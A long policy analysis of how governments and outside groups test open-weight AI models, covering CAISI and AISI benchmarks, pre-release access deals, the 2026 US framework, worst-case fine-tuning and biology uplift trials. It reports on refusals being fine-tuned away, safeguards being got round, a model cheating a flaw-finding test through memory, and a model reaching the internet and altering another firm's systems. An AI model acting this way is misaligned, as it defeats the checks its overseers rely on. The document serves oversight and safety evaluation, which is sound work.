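Two weeks after CAISI published its eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argued that three benchmarks accounted for the large gap. The first was CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI gave DeepSeek's model only some of them and estimated the full score statistically. The second was PortBench, which is private, and the third was ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning that CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard. DeepSeek V4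 Pro scored 32, 44 and 46 percent on the three, while GPT-5.5 scored 71, 78 and 79 percent.

These three benchmarks could have a large effect because CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only hacking benchmark, ARC-AGI-2 was the only one for abstract reasoning, and PortBench was one of two for software engineering. If CAISI divided the weight among that evaluation's nine benchmarks alone, the three would make up half the total (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/10).

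An important advantage of private benchmarks is that developers can't train models on tasks they have never seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked roughly equal to the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but weaker on others, including private ones. Familiarity with public tasks or selective reporting could explain the difference. But outsiders can't check whether a private benchmark is fair or whether its scoring favors some models. CAISI has promised a detailed description of PortBench.

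CAISI also states that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a good reply to any suspicion that it picked tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. That doesn't settle whether those were the right tests, or whether abstract reasoning should count as much as hacking in an assessment that a government might use to judge risk. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 lists no benchmarks for abstract reasoning, so that model's overall lag of six months is not strictly comparable with the eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

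Brand and Lambert point to Epoch AI's general index, which applies a similar statistical method to other benchmarks. On that index, open-weight models have been 3 to 7 months behind closed ones since DeepSeek R1. Both consider the benchmarks flawed, but Brand thinks the true gap is smaller than Lambert does.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that using one set of benchmarks for models of every period is a mistake, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed. An old benchmark can become too easy to separate the best models. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's July report, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview 99.5 percent. Item response theory helps because it lets CAISI add harder benchmarks and still place older models on the same scale. But it describes each model with a single ability score.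 This suits a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro poorly, because it nearly matches the leaders in mathematics but trails far behind them in hacking.

The choice of comparison model also affects cost estimates. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar overall ability, and found that DeepSeek's model ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking skill. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI's comparison is a better guide to what an attacker could save, although AISI based its figures on advertised prices and warns that real costs may vary.

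### When a test understates or overstates ability

Under-elicitation occurs when a test fails to bring out something a model can do. Brand and Lambert object that CAISI and Epoch AI use simple harnesses, and that models do better with the more elaborate ones that developers train them to use. They want testers to give each model its preferred harness and instructions. CAISI uses the same harness and token limits for every model so that differences in score reflect differences between the models. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a government worried about misuse needs to know the most a skilled user could get a model to do.

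AISI says its setup "likely slightly underestimates" the maximum capability of open-weight models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. If so, the true lag is somewhat shorter than 4 to 7 months. The narrowing since 2025 is less likely to be an artifact of this setup, if AISI made about the same effort in its earlier tests.

The error can be large. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a separate body from the British AISI, ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench in the autumn of 2026. According to a news report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the model at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute checked the records and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted an exploit for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The testers then changed three settings for how the harness handled the model's reasoning,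 including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model.

With the new settings, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level of control over V8 in eight tasks, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3's corrected score is close to the 8.70 points Z.ai had published. CAISI had reported about 9.8, but it counted the best of three tries at each task, while the Japanese institute ran each task only once. The first result was so implausible that the testers looked for a mistake. They might not have questioned a score of 5, which would still have been far too low.

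Conclusions from these tests can also become outdated quickly. On October 2, the Japanese institute reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 had been available since August. Four weeks later, it published GLM-5.3's much higher score.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and a model may have seen descriptions of them, or working exploits, during training. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes a related problem found by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the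 original code, which it could compare with the altered version. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this. A high score in such a test may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model would find flaws in code it has never seen.

### From a capability score to actual misuse

A working exploit in a test is stronger evidence than a plausible written answer, because the testers have run the code. But it does not show that the model could break into a real target. The Japanese institute warned, according to 日本時事新聞, that it tested V8 alone, without the barriers that a complete browser puts between a hijacked component and the rest of the computer. AISI's original simulated network had no active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain first.

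The scores also don't show how people have used the models. A government can learn from GLM-5.3's higher score that the newer model could help an attacker more than GLM-5.2 could, but not whether any attacker has chosen it or succeeded with it.

The Japanese institute suggests that companies use test results to help decide which software flaws to repair first. Existing rankings cover how severe a flaw is, whether attackers have already exploited it and how likely they are to do so soon, but not whether a freely available model can write an exploit for it. If a model can, a company could check whether it uses the affected software and whether outsiders can reach it, and if so, move the repair up the list. The institute has not yet tested whether this would improve the order of repairs, and it warns against postponing a repair merely because a model failed the test.

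## Access to models before their weights are published

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release, when anyone could already download it. A government that wants to influence a release needs evidence before the weights are published, and usually needs the developer's help to get it.

### Why timing matters more for open weights

A government can still restrict access to a closed model after its release. On June 12, 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend the export of two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and to stop foreign nationals from using them. The administration feared that foreign intelligence services might obtain the models and that people might use them for cyberattacks. The order worked because Anthropic had never published the weights. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest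 AI models* (2026) reports that the company disabled access to both models within four days.

If a test before publication gives worrying results, the developer of an open-weight model can retrain the model, keep it closed, or delay publication, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, while software companies repair the flaws that the model is good at exploiting.

### What an access agreement has to settle

The developer and the testers have to agree on which version to test, because developers often keep changing a model until they release it. An early version may be weaker than the final one, but testing a nearly finished one leaves less time to fix problems. In August 2026 US officials asked companies for versions as close as possible to public release, according to Axios' *Scoop*. If the testers receive the weights of a model that the developer later publishes, they can check that the published files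 are identical to the ones they tested, whereas with a closed model they have to rely on the company to tell them whether the released version is the same.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards in place. Testing an open-weight model without safeguards shows roughly what the public will have soon after release, whereas the same test on a closed model shows what might happen if the safeguards failed. A thorough test would also include some fine-tuning to see what skills an attacker could add.

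Fine-tuning is easiest if the developer gives testers the weights. The alternative is a hosted interface, in which the model stays on the developer's computers and testers send it requests. This protects the developer's property, but the developer may be able to see the requests, which is unacceptable if they contain secrets about weapons. A company that plans to publish its weights within weeks has less to lose from sharing them than one that plans to keep them private, so full access should in principle be easier to arrange for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

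Judging by GLM-5.2, a month is probably enough time for automated tests, though trials with human participants can take longer. A government holding unreleased models also becomes a target for thieves. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this risk about the details of models and cyber threats that agencies would collect.

Finally, the agreement has to specify who may see the results and who may publish them. Secrecy can encourage a company to cooperate, and some findings would help attackers. But a bank or a foreign government cannot prepare for a model's abilities if only the developer and a few American officials know about them.

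### CAISI's agreements with American companies

In August 2024, under its earlier name, CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for publishing information about the tests and did not include other leading developers.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST, also says that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to follow instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased advanced models. The total seems to include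 tests done after release, so it doesn't show how many were done before.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where a nuclear weapons expert, for example, could judge whether a model's answer was correct without revealing the right answer to the company.

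Four of the five companies have published the weights of some models: OpenAI with gpt-oss, Google with Gemma, Microsoft with Phi and xAI with older versions of Grok. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. NIST does not mention open-weight models, so it is unclear whether the agreements cover them. The announcement describes access to "frontier" models, meaning the most advanced ones, and these companies' open-weight models have generally been weaker than their best closed ones. CAISI could therefore have an agreement with a company and still not receive its open-weight models before their weights are published.

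Several American companies that publish weights, including Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, were not among the five. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in late June the White House was pressing Meta to join. Meta's absence matters because the company intended to publish the weights of a model called Muse Spark 1.2, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). During a security test, the previous version, which was closed, had reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems.

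Even when CAISI has access, the public may not learn what it finds. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned businesses in its reports about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

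CAISI was publishing again by July 8, when it released its GLM-5.2 assessment. But its reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all concern Chinese models, which it could test without any of these agreements. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about the center's independence. If that office can influence what CAISI publishes, outsiders will find it harder to tell why CAISI hasn't published a report on a particular model.

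### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models, and required them to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government communications, decides which models qualify.

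The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and help choose those partners. This part of the order does not authorize officials to require a license or approval before a developer publishes a model. Officials who found a serious danger would have to persuade the developer to wait or find authority in another law.

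The order's threshold concerns only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would fall below it. CAISI's own agreements cover national security risks in general.

The framework excluded open-weight models, although the order did not. Officials finished the framework by August 3 and showed it to selected companies the next day. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the White House had not immediately explained what the tests would measure or how it would report the results. According to Axios, the framework covered only closed models that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. It also stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release. For the models it covered, it called for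 secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees could use them.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part in the government reviews, while Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, which mainly aimed to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks the campaign went too far by also winning an exemption from testing.

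Officials almost immediately suggested that the exemption might be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on August 5 that officials had told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing *WIRED*, reported that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

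By early December 2026 there was no public confirmation that this had happened. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) included among its unanswered questions which models the framework covered. The wider policy was still in dispute in December. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance was promoting the benefits of open-weight models, including lower costs.

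If officials do add open models, which ones are covered will depend largely on how "frontier" is defined. If it means matching the best closed model of the day, open-weight models might never qualify, however capable they became, because they have trailed by several months. A fixed threshold could eventually include them. Claude Mythos 5 was one of the models that Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend in June. By November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated networks, so a threshold fixed at the level of Mythos 5 might have covered a model like it.

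### The joint test of Kimi K3

CAISI and AISI tested one important Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, before its weights were due to be published. Moonshot offered the model as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes published their joint assessment on July 23.

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never made Chrome's V8 engine run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most serious result. The most capable closed models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

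In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. Four publicly available closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

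The test showed that the model could complete the attack, but ten runs are too few to estimate how reliably. If the runs were independent, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 percent (95 percent confidence interval).

It was also a narrower test than either institute usually runs. UK AISI and CAISI attribute this to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" but don't explain the difficulty. A likely reason is that they couldn't run the model on their own servers while Moonshot held the weights, and might have been reluctant to send private test tasks to computers they didn't control. They based Kimi K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is less certain than those of other models.

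The institutes do not say whether Moonshot helped them. The model was already on sale as a service, so the test is not evidence that Moonshot gives foreign governments special access. There is also no public sign that the results affected Moonshot's plans. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that people were already distributing the weights openly by mid-August.

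Still, the case shows that a government may get an early look at a model without an agreement. Some developers announce a model or sell access to it before publishing its weights, perhaps to earn money or to give defenders time to prepare.

| Model | Announced or offered as a service | Weights published | Government results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | Due by July 27 | July 23, by CAISI and AISI |
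| GLM-5.3 | August 14 | About two weeks later | September 17, by CAISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | November 4 | December, by AISI |

Only the Kimi K3 results appeared before the weights were due, and those were preliminary. The institutes may have had private results for the other two models earlier. A developer can also publish the weights on the day it announces the model, leaving no time between the two.

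### What foreign developers share with governments

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have no publicly known agreements giving CAISI or AISI access to their models before release. The American framework gives the four Chinese companies little reason to sign one. An unnamed person familiar with the discussions says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces". Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's model family).

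A Chinese company might also face trouble at home if it gave an unreleased model to an American agency, especially the NSA. Z.ai has shown some interest in outside scrutiny by helping to write the risk management framework with Concordia AI, but that doesn't amount to giving a foreign government access.

The Chinese government has more power over these companies. Webster argues that it could certainly stop them from publishing weights, by legal or other means, and infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. The releases do not show that officials tested the models first. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a registration for public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Officials therefore get some information before a service opens, but the rules focus heavily on content,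 and Webster describes China's regulation as especially well developed for political censorship and monitoring. It is not publicly known whether officials also test unreleased models for hacking or biological risks.

Mistral, a French company, falls under the European Union's AI Act. The Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including through a programming interface, when it needs to investigate serious risks or check compliance. This power covers any company that offers such a model in the EU, including Chinese companies. But it is for investigating particular models, and developers don't have to submit each model for testing before they publish its weights.

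An agreement between governments may therefore offer the best chance of early access to Chinese models. MacCarthy reported in August that the United States and China planned to begin talks on AI safety in September, and he suggested starting with narrow technical problems that concern both countries, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two governments could, for example, warn each other about a model's abilities without sharing its unreleased weights, though each would have to trust the other's tests.

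### Whether voluntary access is enough

Voluntary access has produced evidence. Companies have let CAISI test unreleased models, often with the safeguards removed, and a willing company can also explain how to get the best performance from its model. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists benefits for the companies, including credibility with national security agencies and influence over which partners get early access. A voluntary program is also quick to set up and spares small developers the cost of a licensing system.

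A developer with something to hide can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Unreleased models are another possible gap. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, wants developers to disclose any sufficiently capable system, whatever its stage of development.

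For large American companies, the program may be less voluntary than it sounds. MacCarthy calls it "voluntary in name only", because the government could threaten uncooperative companies with export controls. Lutnick's order to Anthropic made that threat credible. Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought it risky to bypass the review, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterward. This pressure works best on companies that keep their models closed and do a lot of business in the United States, and those companies already provide much of the evidence. It works less well on foreign companies, and hardly at all on a company that has already published its weights.

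In theory, a developer's refusal to take part in testing could itself be informative. If a favorable test result were easy to get and publish, developers with safe models would want one, and people would start to wonder whether the other models were safe. That can't happen while participation and results are secret. The NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

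Many open-weight developers may also be absent for reasons other than hiding a danger. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the August framework excluded their models and that officials left most of them out of the preview. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. Publishing the participants' names and the basic rules would let outsiders see which developers had declined, without revealing any test questions.

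Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after release, it is more important to test beforehand what the model can do without them. Some people argue that removable safeguards make pre-release testing pointless, but this is a reasonable objection only to relying on tests of the safeguards themselves. MacCarthy answers the objection differently, noting that people can also remove safety features from closed models through fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can watch for this and stop it.

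A developer that refuses early access can also hide less about an open-weight model than about a closed one. CAISI has usually published test results within about five weeks of a release, so the developer can conceal a dangerous capability from the government only until then. The delay matters most when a model is much more capable than earlier ones, because someone might have used that time to persuade the developer to postpone the release. Testing later makes little difference when a model only matches what other open-weight models can already do.

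Some companies in the voluntary program now want governments to go further. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Such a law would prevent American developers from declining testing, but it would miss open-weight models if lawmakers defined "most advanced" by comparison with the best closed models. Foreign developers with nothing to lose in the United States could also ignore it.

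MacCarthy would give developers a reason to submit their models by making safety testing a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. A ban on models that failed could stop hosting platforms and cloud companies from offering them, but it would not remove copies already on private computers. Moonshot and Alibaba might submit their models to keep American customers, but a developer that earned little from American customers could still publish its weights untested.

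## Outside evaluators and trials with human users

Universities, nonprofits and private companies also test AI models for dangerous abilities. Like governments, they usually need the developer's permission to test a model before release. Some also run experiments with volunteers to measure how much a model helps a person carry out a task.

### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators can offer specialist skills that a government testing body may lack. In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, spent a week testing two unreleased versions of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. SecureBio ran automated tests, and three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience questioned the model for about 22 hours. SecureBio found that the model sometimes refused a request and then supplied part of the answer,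 which a count of refusals would miss.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, says that outsiders can confirm a developer's claims and bring independent methods. Private evaluators are also independent of the state. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports in June 2026, but they don't have that direct control over a private group.

Evaluators still depend on developers for early access and sometimes for money. SecureBio says in its published principles that it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. It never takes money that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods and writes its own public report, which the developer sees before publication. The developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but cannot make it remove unfavorable findings. These rules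 draw on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

SecureBio does publish unflattering results. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that OpenAI's model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse more than 90 percent. But an evaluator that wants early access to a company's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, regardless of the contract's terms.

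Other developers summarize the outside evaluators' conclusions themselves. Amazon, for example, reports in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) that external reviewers agreed the closed model was safe to release. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

These reports are public, but they leave out some of what a government would most like to know. SecureBio withholds material that could help an attacker. In an article summarized by the UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly recommends that evaluators be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive details about weapons and hacking. Officials would need a private arrangement to see the rest. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions briefing senior decision-makers on how to interpret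 outside evaluations, but an occasional briefing is less dependable than a contract that entitles a government to the full results.

### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Many safety tests measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 open and closed models, which refused from under 10 percent to almost 100 percent of dangerous biology questions. No open-weight model came close to the highest refusal rates among closed models. But even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because users can remove its refusals.

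Tse and colleagues explain that an ordinary test gives only a minimum estimate of what an attacker could get from a model's weights. In worst-case testing, evaluators therefore imitate the attacker. They fine-tune a private copy of the model so that it stops refusing and becomes as good as possible at a harmful task, then test it. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and one without safeguards widens as models get larger.

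An evaluation's result depends on which attacker the evaluators imitate. A lone novice might only download a model that someone else has altered, while a well-funded team could collect specialist data and train the model for weeks. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) criticizes evaluators for often not stating which attacker they assume. He wants them to specify the attacker's skills, knowledge, organization, equipment, money and time before they begin.

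### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one copy of the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and it then refused almost none while keeping its general abilities. They trained other copies to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

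The tests were meant to show whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model at this level meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat, beyond the help they could get elsewhere. The reference point was OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the biology copy beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the other three. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

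Training a copy of the model for hacking made little difference. That copy did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. Like the other models tested, it could not complete any of the simulated networks without hints. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need about 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three quarters of the puzzles. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system.

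To estimate marginal risk, OpenAI also tested DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that were already available. The copy of gpt-oss fine-tuned for biology generally did best, mostly by small margins. But on most of the tests, at least one of the other models matched or nearly matched the score gpt-oss got before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They had not fine-tuned the other models, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss would add to what an attacker could already build.

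SecureBio helped run four more biology tests. On average, the biology copy scored about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a web browser. This was slightly less reassuring than OpenAI's own tests, in which the copy mostly trailed o3. SecureBio and METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were among the outsiders who gave feedback on the study. But OpenAI designed the simulated attack, and its Safety Advisory Group judged the results. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either field.

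The worst case could be worse than OpenAI estimated. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Outsiders can try this because the weights are public, though few have training methods as good as OpenAI's.

Fine-tuning tests can also show whether a developer's precautions last. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, with no clear effect on its biology scores. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which more targeted filtering made a model over ten times as resistant to relearning dangerous biology as safeguards added after the main training. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a study by a group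 of universities, companies and nonprofits of models trained on biological data rather than ordinary text. The study found that common techniques could recover knowledge that filtering was supposed to keep out. A government therefore shouldn't accept "we filtered the data" as evidence of safety unless someone has tried to undo the filtering's effect.

### Outside tests in 2026

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model, apart from OpenAI's, whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. The Singapore Consensus calls for testing under malicious fine-tuning but says it is unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

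The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 was a partial step forward. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped write, report that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.ai published the weights. They call worst-case fine-tuning tests a necessary step for open-weight releases, but they do not mention whether the partners fine-tuned GLM-5.3. Their account also gives no scores, so governments cannot learn from it what the partners found.

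Evaluators can also test altered models that other people have already published. In *Guardrails Under Test*, a CTC Sentinel article, Hadley (2026) describes a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse, run by Tech Against Terrorism, the organization he directs. He reports almost no guardrails on open-weight models altered to remove their refusals. Unlike OpenAI, Tech Against Terrorism did not have to guess an attacker's budget, because the altered models were already available. The test shows that these models will answer, but not whether their answers would be much use to a terrorist.

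### A laboratory trial with novices

Even a model that answers well may not help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Human trials measure uplift, the improvement in a person's ability from using a model, by randomly assigning some people to work with a model and others to work without one. From June to August 2025, Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial in a biology laboratory to date.

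Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use AI models. Over eight weeks, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered their main comparison in advance, and the people judging the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

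Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if models had doubled the odds of success. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell growing, where 68.8 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

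Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of novices would succeed at a task without AI, the best estimate is that 28 percent would succeed with it, but the true figure could plausibly be from 15 to 52 percent. The trial is evidence against a very large benefit from AI in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

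None of the models had open weights. Participants used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, and the researchers blocked models from other companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial, and employees of several AI developers helped design it. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. They published their analysis plan and code, so outsiders can check the calculations.

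### Where benchmarks and human trials disagree

A computer-based trial gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The main models were closed, and about 90 percent of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The trial had only 57 participants, however, and ten of them did all the question-and-answer tests.

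The two trials used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected this knowledge to help participants in Active Site's laboratory, predicting on average that 27 percent of those with models would finish the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those without.

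Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in on-screen tasks, where models working alone often did better than novices using them.

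The laboratory trial may also understate what a determined person could achieve. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, although this could have helped them find mistakes. A criminal with more time might learn to use the models better, and others might build tools that make the models easier to use. One of the trial's senior researchers therefore warns, in an essay published by METR (2026), against treating such trials as the sole basis for judging risk. On the other hand, the trial gave participants an equipped laboratory and supplied their materials. Having to obtain materials might stop a real attacker before any of these tasks began.

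Benchmarks are better for measuring what a model knows, and laboratory trials are better for measuring what novices can do with that knowledge. Neither establishes how much a model would help an expert, who needs less teaching and is better at spotting the model's mistakes. In its essay, METR calls for trials with expert teams but expects them to be much harder to run, partly because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define.

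### Applying the trials to open-weight models

Participants in Active Site's trial received GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025, and CAISI later judged the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about equal to it in general ability. The trial may therefore give a rough idea of how much an open-weight model from early 2026 would help a novice. It is a poorer guide to stronger models released since, or to a copy fine-tuned for harmful biology. Researchers could test such a copy by giving it to novices under strict supervision, with harmless tasks like Active Site's.

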